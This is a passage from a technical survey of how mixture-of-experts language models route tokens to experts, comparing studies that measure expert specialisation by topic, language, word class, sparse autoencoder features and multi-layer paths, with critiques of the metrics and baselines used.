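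When the researchers trained the same configurations on Dolma 3, an ordinary training mixture, the correlation between the resulting losses and the testbed scores fell to −0.28. They conclude that loss on ordinary text is too noisy to guide choices at this scale. Alternatively, a router's ability to separate languages may only weakly predict how well it handles mostly English text. In models 35 times larger, also trained on Dolma 3, balancing over more passages lowered the loss, especially on specialised text such as mathematics. That fits their account, but without known domains they could not check whether purity had also risen.

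Purity also varied with depth. In eight-layer models with experts in four layers, purity was low in the first expert layer and higher in the last than in any of the one-layer models. A single figure for a whole model would not show this difference. Purity here also excludes generic tokens, which make up about half of the text, so even a perfect score would not let a person predict where those tokens go.

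### Topics on the Pile

The best-known test on ordinary text uses the Pile, a public collection divided by source into subsets such as GitHub, ArXiv and PubMed. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues measured what share of each Mixtral expert's tokens came from each subset. They found no obvious pattern by topic and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely.

Lasy and colleagues repeated the analysis on gpt-oss-20b, a newer model that runs four of 32 experts in each layer. They processed about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets and calculated the preference ratio for every pair of expert and subset in an early, a middle and a late layer. The ratios clustered around 1, although a few experts had high ratios for subsets such as GitHub or ArXiv. If the experts had matched the subsets, most ratios would have been near 0 and a few very high.

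Top-k routing doesn't explain this result. The model has room for only eight separate groups of four experts, too few for each of the 16 subsets to have its own, but related subsets could have shared a group. If the subsets were of equal size and each group served two of them, the ratios would have been 8 for those two and 0 for the other 14.

The experiment is good evidence that experts in this model do not generally specialise by source. It is weaker evidence about topics, because one source can contain many kinds of text. Lasy and colleagues also acknowledge that experts might specialise in features that cut across the subsets, such as syntax. The few strong preferences hardly affect the overall distribution, but they could still help someone describe those particular experts.

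### Domain experts or a standing committee

Two studies of Qwen3-30B, which runs eight of the 128 experts in each layer, reach nearly opposite conclusions. One of them, *DBES*, recorded routing while two versions of the model answered questions from nine datasets in fields such as law, medicine and code. Its domain isolation score for a dataset is one minus the average cosine similarity between that dataset's expert usage and each other dataset's. The score is 0 when all the datasets use the experts in the same proportions and 1 when they share none.

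The two Qwen models scored between 0.38 and 0.64, with the highest score in law. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.22 and 0.40. The researchers describe the Qwen models as modular and DeepSeek-R1 as more collaborative. They counted only tokens that the models generated, so some of the isolation may reflect the form of the answers, because a computer program differs from a legal answer in layout and punctuation as well as in topic.

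In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-30B, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark whose 57 subjects they sorted into nine domains. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities and listed the top k experts, where k is the number the model runs per token. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either. The average for Qwen3-30B was 0.87, or about 7.4 shared experts out of eight, compared with 0.5 shared experts expected by chance.

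They call the most consistent of these experts a standing committee. An expert qualified if it was on the list for more than 80% of domains and its rank was both high on average and stable. Committees had between one and five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts out of 64 held 70.5% of the routing weight. Suppressing the committee in any one of the three layers they highlight cut that model's accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They acknowledge that they did not suppress other experts for comparison, so the drop doesn't show that committee members matter more than other busy experts.

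The choice of tokens probably explains much of the conflict with *DBES*. By default, Wang and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each input. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, so the last token may have been identical in every domain, which would lead to similar routing. Their Gini coefficients also suggest this explanation. OLMoE averaged 0.90, while a layer that always used the same eight of its 64 experts equally would have 0.875. A model trained to balance its expert loads would rarely have loads this unequal over a whole body of text.

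Wang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text grouped by language and again found small committees, so the multiple-choice format cannot fully explain them. But the members changed considerably. In six of the 14 layers for which they list committees on both kinds of text, the committee for web text had no members in common with the one for exam subjects.

A standing committee can also coexist with strong specialisation. Suppose half of each token's selections go to experts that serve every domain, and the other half go to experts reserved for the token's own domain. If each selection is counted separately, the mutual information is half of H(D), yet the token's full set of experts always identifies its domain. Wang and colleagues describe a looser version. Common words such as "the" and "in" went to committee members across domains, while technical terms were spread over many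 other experts depending on context. The common words resemble the generic tokens that Falke and colleagues' reference router left free.

Even when two domains share an expert, they may use different parts of it. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tests this by selecting a small fraction of neurons, 6.25% or 12.5%, for each domain. The neurons within an expert ranked in different orders for different domains, which would not happen if routing were the only source of differences between domains. With the size of the routing weights removed from the scores, the selected neurons overlapped by 68–81% within a domain and by 19–37% between domains. So an expert that looks like a generalist in the routing table may be more specialised inside than its routing can show.

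### Routing by language

The evidence for specialised experts is stronger for languages than for topics. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* studied Qwen3-30B on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test with the same 900 questions in every language, so differences in topic cannot explain the results. In the final layer, languages that are related or share a script, such as Russian and Ukrainian or Chinese and Japanese, had similar routing. Routing differed between languages most in the early and late layers and least in the middle.

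Languages probably divide more cleanly than topics because they share fewer tokens. An English contract and an English recipe both contain "the" and "of", whereas Thai and Hebrew have little in common beyond digits and punctuation.

The researchers then looked for experts tied to one language. In each layer, they took the 15 experts used most for each of ten languages. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40% of the expert's use, with the ten languages weighted equally. To test what these experts do, they blocked them in five layers at a time while the model solved school mathematics problems in eight languages.

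Blocking a language's exclusive experts in the early layers lowered accuracy in that language from 84.5% to 73.1% on average, and from 54.8% to 6.8% in Swahili. Blocking them in the middle layers made almost no difference. In the late layers, it lowered average accuracy to 78.4%, and the model often answered in the wrong language. The French consistency score, which measures whether answers stay in the right language, fell from 88.0 to 3.6, although accuracy in French rose slightly. These results show that the experts play some role in language, which routing counts alone could not have shown.

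### Preferring Spanish and handling only Spanish

"Exclusive" is a misleading name for these experts. The 40% threshold allows up to 60% of an expert's use to come from the other nine languages, and one expert can count as exclusive to two languages. The threshold requires a preference ratio above 4 but a purity of only 0.4. Blocking one language's exclusive experts usually had little effect on the others, but blocking Bengali's in the early layers lowered Swahili accuracy from 54.8% to 34.4%, and blocking Swahili's lowered Bengali accuracy from 84.8% to 72.8%.

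How exclusive an expert looks also depends on the text. Suppose the router sends an expert 40% of Spanish tokens and 5% of tokens in every other language. On text split equally among ten languages, including Spanish, 47% of the expert's tokens are Spanish, so it passes the threshold. On text that is 2% Spanish, only 14% of its tokens are Spanish, even with the same router. Spanish is still overrepresented among the expert's tokens, by a factor of 4.7 on the first text and 7 on the second, but calling it the Spanish expert would misdescribe most of what it receives on the second text.

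Lasy and colleagues raise this objection to several reports of specialised experts. Other researchers have found experts that are selected more often for particular languages, and have removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its ability to write code. Such results show that an expert is used for a language or task. Showing that it is used for nothing else would require measuring its purity on text as varied as the model's normal input.

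A preference may not be enough to predict individual decisions. In the example, learning that a token is Spanish raises the chance that it goes to this expert from about 6% to 40% on the second text. At 40%, the best guess for any one Spanish token is still that the router will not choose this expert.

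## Which concepts to compare with: topics, word types or finer features

A low match between experts and topics can mean that the routing is hard to describe, or only that topics are the wrong concepts for describing it. In the running example, Router S shares 1 of a possible 2 bits with the four domains. But each micro-domain goes to a single expert, so the router shares both bits with the eight micro-domains. A person with a list of eight phrases could predict every decision.

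Trained networks can also sort inputs by categories that the labels leave out. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) examined a model that reconstructs drawings. Its router grouped the drawings by how they looked, so some cats that resembled faces went to the face expert. With 23 experts, pencils drawn at different angles went to different experts. Comparing this routing with the class labels would make it look less orderly than it is.

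### Finer categories never lower mutual information

Suppose that every micro-domain M belongs to exactly one domain D. Knowing M then settles D, so M and D together say no more about the expert E than M does alone. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(E; M) = I(E; M, D) = I(E; D) + I(E; M | D)

The last term is the information about E that the micro-domain adds once the domain is known. It is an average of the mutual informations within each domain, none of which can be negative, so I(E; M) is at least as large as I(E; D).

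Router S splits code tokens equally between two experts, and the micro-domain determines which expert each token goes to. The last term is therefore 1 bit, and the total rises from 1 bit to 2. Under Router T, the domain alone determines the expert, so the last term is 0.

Splitting categories can't lower the score, so a higher score with finer categories doesn't show that they describe the routing better. If every word in the vocabulary is its own category, even the arbitrary Router H scores the full 2 bits.

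| | Router T | Router S | Router H | Router C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information with 4 domains (bits) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Information with 8 micro-domains (bits) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Information with single words (bits) | up to 2 | up to 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Purity with micro-domains | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Domains that reach each expert in use | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Scores normalised by the entropy of the labels can fall when the labels are finer. With eight equal micro-domains as the labels, that entropy is 3 bits, and Router T's score falls from 1 to 0.67 while Router S's rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The two routers then tie on every measure in the previous section. The remaining difference is that Router T groups related micro-domains and Router S groups unrelated ones.

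### Sampling bias

Finer categories also increase the upward bias that comes from estimating mutual information on a limited sample. If C categories and E experts are unrelated, the average estimate from N routed tokens is about

(C − 1)(E − 1) / 2N nats

This follows from the standard result that 2N times the estimate is approximately chi-squared with (C − 1)(E − 1) degrees of freedom, and the mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom.

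With 64 experts and a million routed tokens, the bias is about 0.0003 nats for 10 categories and 0.16 nats (0.23 bits) for 5,000, which a reader could mistake for a weak but real pattern. The estimate for 5,000 categories is also rough, because the tokens are spread over 320,000 combinations of category and expert, about three per combination on average. Shuffling the expert assignments therefore gives a safer baseline than the formula. When the labels belong to whole documents, the shuffle should keep each document's tokens together, because a thousand tokens from one contract are much weaker evidence than a thousand from different contracts.

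### Word classes

*Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024) tested Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that routing follows syntax. The study ran Mixtral and five other models on 5,000 English sentences, with each word labelled as, for example, a noun, verb or punctuation.

For each word class and layer, the measure was the share of the class's tokens handled by the k experts that handled the most, where k is the number of experts the model runs per token. The average share ranged from 39% to 52% across the six models, compared with 7% to 25% if every class had been spread evenly across the experts. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts handled 85% of punctuation.

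The comparison with an even spread is weak, because unequal loads raise the score even when word class has no influence. Router C would score 100% for every class, against an expected 25%. Antoine and colleagues also report a measure without this flaw, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each expert's mix of word classes and the mix in the whole text. Its average over experts ranged from 0.21 in DBRX to 0.73 in Qwen1.5-MoE. If they had weighted the experts by load, this average would have been the mutual information between expert and word class. Word class and routing are therefore related, though Antoine and colleagues find it hard to say what counts as a large divergence.

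The researchers then trained a small network to predict a token's word class from the experts chosen for it at every layer. It was right for 75% of tokens in OLMoE and up to 89% in Phi-3.5-MoE. Guessing each word's most common class, without any routing data, was right for 91%. The researchers consider their result impressive because the network never saw the word. But routers often send the same word to the same experts, so the network may have recognised words and inferred their classes. Testing it on words that belong to two classes, such as "run", would show whether routing reflects the class or only the word, but the paper doesn't report results for these words separately.

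The prediction is also the reverse of what legibility requires, which is predicting the routing choices from the concept. It might be possible to tell that a token is a noun from its sequence of choices through 32 layers, but knowing that it is a noun could still leave thousands of possible sequences.

### What experts receive and what they promote

Herbst and colleagues derived their categories from the model itself. A language model stores an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with related meanings or forms tend to have similar vectors. The researchers grouped these vectors into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. One of the 10 clusters contained word fragments, one of the 1,000 contained economic terms, and one of the 5,000 was about bees.

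They calculated the share of an expert's tokens in each cluster, Pᵢ, and compared it with the average for all experts in the layer, Q. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two, minus a baseline:

Sᵢ = JSD(Pᵢ, Q) − expected JSD(random sample of nᵢ tokens from Q, Q)

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens the expert processed. The baseline removes the divergence that would arise by chance in a sample of that size. For an OLMoE expert with an average load in their sample of a million tokens, the baseline should be less than 0.01 bits even with 5,000 clusters.

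Each expert received two scores, one based on the tokens that the router sent to it and one based on the tokens that it promoted. The second score came from multiplying the expert's output by the vocabulary vectors and recording which next tokens it made more likely. The second score is unreliable in early layers, whose outputs are still far from a prediction.

In the late layers of OLMoE, the scores for promoted tokens rose sharply, and they were far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that these experts perform narrow tasks and do not cover broad domains. They describe three experts in detail:

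| Apparent role | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in LaTeX (layer 15) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing game terms (layer 14) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Fragments of Asian and African names (layer 9) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

Splitting the categories further never lowers the divergence or mutual information before the baseline is subtracted, so narrow specialisation has to be judged by how much the score rises, not just by whether it is higher at the finest setting. Router T's experts each score 0.55 bits with either four domains or eight micro-domains as categories, because they make no distinctions within a domain. Scores for Router S's experts rise from 0.31 to 0.55. Scores for the first two experts in the table rise steeply and are still rising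 between 1,000 and 5,000 clusters, which supports the conclusion that these experts promote a narrow range of tokens.

The game expert promotes terms such as "raid" and "spell" in its output, but it mostly receives words such as "and" and "of", which occur in every kind of text. Its low score for received tokens doesn't mean that its routing is arbitrary, since the router may select it for "and" only in discussions of games. Vocabulary clusters cannot detect this because they treat every "and" alike. Predicting such routing requires concepts that take context into account.

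### Related or unrelated specialities

A sparse autoencoder can provide finer features for the comparison. It is an auxiliary network that represents a model's internal activity with a few active features out of many, each usually easier to describe than a neuron. Its encoder converts the model's vector for a token into feature values and keeps only the largest. Its decoder then approximately reconstructs the original vector from those values. The features depend on the surrounding text, so the same word can activate different ones in different sentences.

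Lasy and colleagues used these features to test two accounts of specialisation. Text contains far more micro-domains than a layer has experts, so some micro-domains must share an expert. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, similar micro-domains share an expert, as in Router T. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, an expert handles several unrelated micro-domains, as in Router S.

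They first showed that features predict routing better than words do. For each expert, they trained a classifier to predict from the active features whether the router would select it. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive guesses that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found). In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the classifiers' average F1 was 0.73. A table of which experts each word usually goes to scored 0.30, and a table that also used the previous word scored 0.36. The gap was smaller in OLMoE, where the classifiers scored 0.74 and the tables scored 0.56 and 0.63. The features have an advantage because they come from the model's own activity shortly before the router acts. Still, the tables scored so low in gpt-oss-20b that a list of words probably couldn't describe its routing well.

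To compare the two hypotheses, the researchers picked the 20 features for each expert that best distinguished when the router selected it. They estimated how much each feature raised the expert's score relative to the score needed for selection, and favoured features that did so mainly on tokens the expert received. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They reasoned that if an expert covered one topic, its 20 features would fall into one cluster. Each expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b.

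For comparison, 20 features placed at random among 50 equal clusters would occupy about

50 × [1 − (49/50)²⁰] = 16.6 clusters

The researchers infer that experts have some thematic coherence but still cover many unrelated subjects. The claim of coherence is doubtful because the clusters are probably unequal in size. If five clusters held two-thirds of the features, 20 random features would occupy only about 10.9 clusters. A better baseline would draw 20 random features from the real clusters.

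Expecting one cluster per expert is also too strict a test of the domain hypothesis, because a broad domain such as code could include clusters about imports, brackets and error messages. Ten domains of equal size would each span about five of the 50 clusters. The observed counts are about twice that, so they are still evidence against experts devoted to one domain, but weaker evidence than a comparison with one cluster suggests.

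A large count cannot distinguish Router S from Router H either, because an arbitrary division of the vocabulary would also scatter an expert's features. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that routing in these models is not arbitrary, because written descriptions of the features help readers predict it. One randomly chosen expert from gpt-oss-20b responds to injury words such as "bruised", code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. A person could learn that list, although no single topic covers it.

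The researchers also limited how many active features the classifier could use for each token. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, F1 rose from 0.28 with one feature to 0.62 with eight and 0.79 with 128. They take this as a sign that routing depends on many distinct concepts. The increase is weak evidence for the superposed hypothesis, because a single domain could also need many features, and the strongest feature on a token may be unrelated to the token's domain.

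### Why a router might combine unrelated text

Lasy and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect superposed specialisation. One is that a network can store two features in the same neurons with little interference if they are rarely active together. Unrelated micro-domains rarely occur together, so an expert that handles both can reuse the same neurons for them.

However, an expert processes one token at a time. Import statements and comments often occur in the same file, but a token rarely belongs to both, so they should not interfere much either. The argument is stronger if related micro-domains have similar internal representations but need different treatment, because an expert would then have difficulty distinguishing them. If they need the same treatment, keeping them together would be more efficient. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by meaning or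 by the processing they need.

The toy networks of Chaudhari and colleagues offer only partial support. In one experiment, they trained 100 networks for each of two ways of setting the initial weights. Each network had ten experts and 100 artificial features. Experts that stored more features without overlap were used less on arbitrary inputs and much more when those features were present, with one exception. So a router can learn to match inputs to what its experts store. But artificial features have no meanings, so the experiment cannot show whether real routers group related or unrelated subjects.

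The other reason is load balancing. A passage usually comes from one domain, so if training pushes the router to use all experts equally within each passage, every expert must take an equal share of every domain. The mutual information between expert and domain then falls to zero, and an expert could specialise only in part of each domain, such as brackets in code and dates in law.

Falke and colleagues found an effect of balancing scope that supports this mechanism, but it is less clear that the mechanism explains the models Lasy and colleagues studied. OLMoE's developers trained it on batches of four million tokens, which would contain many domains. The argument applies to OLMoE only if they balanced the load separately over much smaller parts of each batch. OpenAI has not published the batch size for gpt-oss. Researchers could test the mechanism directly by training the same model with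 several balancing scopes and counting the feature clusters in each version.

### What each expert contributes

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, reach a more orderly picture by asking what experts contribute after the router has selected them. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features for each layer. Write the layer's output as y = Σ gⱼ uⱼ, where gⱼ is the gate weight and uⱼ the output of expert j. The encoder multiplies y by a fixed vector wᵢ for each feature i and adds a constant bᵢ. For an active feature, the value is therefore

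fᵢ = wᵢ · y + bᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ (wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ

The equation is exact and divides the value of every active feature among the experts that produced it. If two experts have gate weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their outputs match the feature's vector with strengths of 1 and 4, they contribute 0.6 and 1.6. The second expert supplies 73% of the total despite its smaller gate weight. The researchers set negative contributions to zero because a feature that an expert suppressed completely would never appear in the data.

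They ranked the eight selected experts by gate weight for each token, and by contribution to each active feature. In layer 30, the top three gate weights averaged 0.231, 0.169 and 0.137, and the eighth averaged 0.074. The top three shares of a feature averaged 0.512, 0.185 and 0.115, and the eighth averaged 0.005. The two rankings could put different experts first.

Some of this concentration would arise without specialisation, because ranking random numbers also puts the large ones first. If the eight contributions were random draws from an exponential distribution, the largest would average 34% of the total. The observed 51% is well above that, but replacing the features with randomly chosen vectors would give a more informative comparison.

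The researchers say an expert dominates a feature if it supplies, on average, at least 20% of the positive contributions when the feature is active. In layer 30, 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert and 14% had none. On average, about half of the features an expert dominated had no other dominant expert.

To find out what these features were about, the researchers sampled up to 2,000 from each expert in layer 30 and had GPT-5.5 describe them. They then asked it whether each description fitted a theme, and compared the results with features sampled from the other 127 experts:

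| Expert and theme | Share of the expert's features | Share of other experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| 50: Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57: front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1: geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76: arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These shares are far above chance, but they come from four experts that the researchers chose as illustrations. Expert 72 has two unrelated themes, which GPT-5.5 labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness". One of the expert's features is active only on the "less than or equal to" sign in the loop of a binary search.

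GPT-5.5 also named all 128 experts and sorted the names into 11 groups. Computing had 28 experts, and mathematics and reasoning had 20. Another 36, more than a quarter of the layer, belonged to three groups that are not subjects (the form of the text, language, and names and identifiers), so they would not fit naturally in a list of topics. One model produced the descriptions, names and groups, and another might have divided the experts differently. Still, the groups suggest that topics and form both matter within the same layer.

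### Selection and contribution can disagree

Lasy and colleagues look at features that are active before the router acts to find which ones lead it to select an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues look at features in the layer's output to find which expert produced them. Because the two studies measure different things, finding a Java expert does not necessarily contradict the claim that experts combine unrelated subjects.

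Suppose Router S ran a second expert alongside the first for every token. Expert 1 would still receive both import statements and contract clauses. If the second expert supplied nearly all of the output for contract clauses, expert 1 would have two specialities judged by the tokens it receives, but only one judged by what it contributes to the output. Both descriptions would be correct, but someone who relied on the one based on contribution would fail to predict half of what expert 1 receives.

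The theme shares also count features rather than tokens, so expert 50 could dominate thousands of rarely active Java features and still receive mostly other text. If loads are equal, the router selects each of the 128 experts for about 6% of tokens. If Java made up 2% of the text and every Java token went to expert 50, about two-thirds of the expert's tokens would come from other text.

If an expert supplies 20% of a feature on average, the router must select it for at least 20% of the tokens on which the feature is active, more than three times the average rate. So a Java description should help a reader predict some of the tokens that reach expert 50, even if it misses most of the others.

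The studies also differ in their models, the number of experts per layer, and how they judge whether features belong together. Neither applies both measures to the same experts, so it is not yet known how much of the disagreement comes from the difference between selection and contribution. Selection is the relevant measure for legibility. The mixed speciality of expert 72 also shows that contribution does not always yield a single theme.

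*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, a single number that uses sparse autoencoder features to measure how far experts specialise. The index did not rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models improved. The paper suggests that there may be an optimal degree of specialisation. A rise and fall during training is compatible with that idea, but testing it would require changing specialisation while keeping the rest of the training the same.

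### Paths through several layers

Even if individual experts receive unrelated kinds of text, the sequence of experts across layers may distinguish them. Suppose the running example had two layers, with Router S in the first and Router T in the second. Expert 1 in the first layer receives both import statements and contract clauses, but the second layer sends them to different experts. The two choices together identify each of the eight micro-domains, which neither layer does alone.

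Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, argue that real models work this way and that researchers should interpret paths instead of experts. They followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording the highest-scoring expert in each layer. Colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times took visibly different paths. They also grouped tokens that took exactly the same path through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat.

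*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* reports similar groups for punctuation, people's names and verbs of speech such as "said". The groups appeared under ordinary routing and became more concentrated when the researchers encouraged neighbouring layers to make the same choice.

Ye and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that a router can respond only to the part of a token's vector that lies in the space spanned by the rows of its matrix, one per expert. In gpt-oss-20b, that part has at most 32 of the vector's 2,880 dimensions. They found that the part one layer's router can use predicted the next layer's top expert only about 35% of the time. Successive routers therefore seem to sort tokens by different properties, which would make a path more specific than any one expert.

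They also found that the visible part contained less information about a token's language, position and identity than the rest of the vector, especially in the middle layers. The visible part has fewer dimensions, which could explain some of this, so a random part of the same size would be a fairer comparison. But the word-based predictions of Lasy and colleagues for gpt-oss-20b show a similar pattern, with F1 falling from 0.47 in layer 4 to 0.30 in layer 12, then recovering to 0.37 in layer 20.

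To test whether it is the visible part that organises tokens by meaning, Ye and colleagues separately clustered the visible part, the invisible part and the whole vector. They used 32 clusters in each of the nine layers and grouped tokens that had the same sequence of clusters. An automated judge rated at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three cases. But in samples of ten tokens per group, groups based on the visible part contained 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the invisible part and 1.4 for the whole vector. Groups based on the invisible part were therefore mostly repetitions of one word, while those based on the visible part more often brought different words together. This is good evidence about the information available to the router, but the clusters are a proxy for its actual choices.

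Paths are also coherent partly because they divide the tokens so finely. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, and the researchers had about ten million tokens. Splitting experts into paths, like splitting labels, can never lower the mutual information between the two, and it increases the sampling bias. Tokens routed to the same expert at each of nine layers are likely to be similar even if the routing at each layer follows only a rough pattern.

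Long paths are harder to predict, too. If a reader could predict the top expert in each layer 80% of the time, and the errors were independent, the reader would get all nine layers right only 13% of the time. The paper shows that thousands of paths have coherent groups of tokens, which lets a person explain a path after seeing it, but it does not test whether anyone could predict the path.

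## Whether the same meaning gets the same experts

Comparing experts with concepts requires a list of concepts, and the score depends on which list the researcher picks. Another approach avoids the list by comparing the experts that the router selects for two inputs with a known relation, such as a sentence and its paraphrase. For a person to predict routing from a text's meaning, the router should select the same experts when only the wording changes and different ones when the meaning changes.

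### Routing agreement

Researchers usually measure the overlap between two tokens' experts with Jaccard similarity (the number of shared experts divided by the number of distinct experts across both sets). If the model runs k experts per token and two tokens share m of them, the similarity is m / (2k − m). With k equal to 4, sharing one, two or three experts gives 0.14, 0.33 or 0.6. Some researchers report m / k instead, which gives 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for the same overlaps. Researchers compute agreement for each layer, then plot it by depth or average it across layers.

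A weighted version adds up the smaller of the two gate weights for each expert and divides by the sum of the larger ones. *From Concentration to Differentiation and Back* (2026) tried both versions on 3,105 groups of answers to reasoning problems. Ignoring the weights changed the absolute values, but model families kept the same order, so the simpler measure probably loses little.

Two unrelated tokens share some experts by chance, and the percentage depends on the model. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) warns of this in its own comparison of three models. Phi-3.5-MoE runs two of 16 experts, so with equal loads an unrelated token would share 12.5% of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B runs eight of 256, so the figure is 3%.

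Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, correct for this with the formula

Agreement = (m − m₀) / (k − m₀)

Here m is the average number of shared experts, and m₀ is the number expected by chance, k²/N, where k is the number of experts in each set and N is the total number of experts. The result is 0 at chance and 1 when the sets are identical. m₀ is 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1, which selects eight of 256 experts, and 0.5 for Mixtral, which selects two of eight.

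The value k²/N assumes equal loads. When loads are unequal, unrelated tokens meet more often at the busy experts. If expert i has load fᵢ, the router selects it for a share kfᵢ of tokens, so two unrelated tokens both receive it with probability (kfᵢ)². Adding this up over the experts gives

m₀ = k² Σ fᵢ² = (k²/N)(1 + c²)

where c is the coefficient of variation of the loads. The value of 0.257 that Molodtsov and colleagues report for a balanced language model would raise m₀ by only 7%. If half the experts were idle and the rest equally busy, c would be 1 and m₀ would double.

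The loads must come from the same layer and the same kind of text, because a model with balanced loads overall can still rely on a few experts for a narrow subject. In a second experiment, Olson and colleagues recorded the text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote while playing a game about scientific discovery, and used a sparse autoencoder to group tokens that activated the same feature. For the feature associated with "hypothesis", all seven tokens they list, from "scientific" to "giving", had the same five most frequent experts. They conclude that experts specialise in patterns of reasoning. But their lists for other features show the same five experts for "I", "helps" and "limitations". These may be the experts that the layer used most on this text, in which case much of the agreement would be due to chance.

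As with mutual information, shuffling can replace the formula for the baseline. The average overlap between the experts chosen for each token and those chosen for a token from an unrelated sentence in the same collection gives a baseline that already accounts for unequal expert loads.

### A wording test and a meaning test

The running example shows what each router should score on two tests. The wording test uses a paraphrase that changes every word but stays in the same micro-domain. The meaning test uses the same word in a micro-domain from another domain.

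| | Router T | Router S | Router H | Router C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Wording test | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Wording test, corrected for chance | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| Meaning test | 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| Meaning test, corrected for chance | −0.33 | −0.11 | 1 | undefined |

A legible router should score high on the wording test and low on the meaning test. Router H does the opposite, because it sends a new word to the old expert only a quarter of the time but always sends a repeated word there. Router C gets full agreement on both tests, but it would for any two tokens, so its corrected score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

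Router S does slightly worse than Router T on the meaning test because its experts combine unrelated micro-domains. It sends the word "import" to expert 1 both in a line of code and in a contract about importing goods. A person with the list of eight phrases would predict both choices, so a router can fail the meaning test on some pairs and still be legible.

Real paraphrases keep some of the original words, which inflates the agreement score of a router like H. If half the words stay the same, Router H picks the same expert for all of those and for a quarter of the others, so its agreement is 0.625, or 0.5 after correction. A fair test of wording would count only the words that changed.

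A router can pass both tests and still not be legible. It could recognise thousands of meanings and assign each to an expert arbitrarily. Paraphrases would then always go to the same expert, and different meanings would usually go to different ones, but a person would need the full list of assignments to predict the routing.

### One word in two senses

Olson and colleagues ran a meaning test on 1,000 pairs of sentences from Words in Context, a dataset in which the sentences in each pair share a target word, used in the same sense in some pairs and in different senses in others. They asked the model to define the word in its context, then supplied the start of a line of reasoning that ended with the word again, so that the word had the same immediate surroundings each time.

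All three models selected more of the same experts when the senses matched, and the gap was wider in the intermediate layers. Averaged over layers, the t-statistic was 12.1 for DeepSeek-R1, 11.1 for Mixtral-8x22B and 7.8 for Mixtral-8x7B. These values leave little doubt that a difference exists, but they are a poorer measure of its size. If the pairs divided evenly between the two conditions, the gaps were about 0.77, 0.70 and 0.49 standard deviations. Assuming normal distributions, a random same-sense pair would then have more overlap than a random different-sense pair about 71% of the time in DeepSeek-R1 and 64% of the time in Mixtral-8x7B, compared with 50% by chance. Sense clearly influences the routing, but whether the senses match is a weak predictor of a particular pair's overlap.

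The researchers suggest that sensitivity to meaning emerges as models get larger. They acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 also has far more experts per layer and was trained differently, so three models cannot establish which of these differences matters. Asking for a definition may also make the model attend to the word's sense more than it would in ordinary reading.

Sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to share a subject. Two sentences about a financial bank probably both mention money, so the router could be responding to the subject and not to the sense. The published version of the study, *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025), adds an experiment that keeps the context fixed and replaces the target word with a similar or a dissimilar one. This experiment also found statistically significant evidence that routing depends on meaning. A pure hash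 router would show no difference between the two kinds of replacement, because any new word would reach the old expert at the chance rate. However, similar words could also resemble each other in word class or frequency, which may explain part of the effect.

Ternovtsii and Bilak give a memorable example that is easy to overinterpret. They compared the experts that one of their small models selected for the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". Within a layer, this model selects four of 1,024 experts three times in succession. The Jaccard overlap between the two contexts was 14.3% for each of the first two selections and 33.3% for the third. They describe the 14.3% overlap as 86% different experts and take it to show that routing is genuinely semantic.

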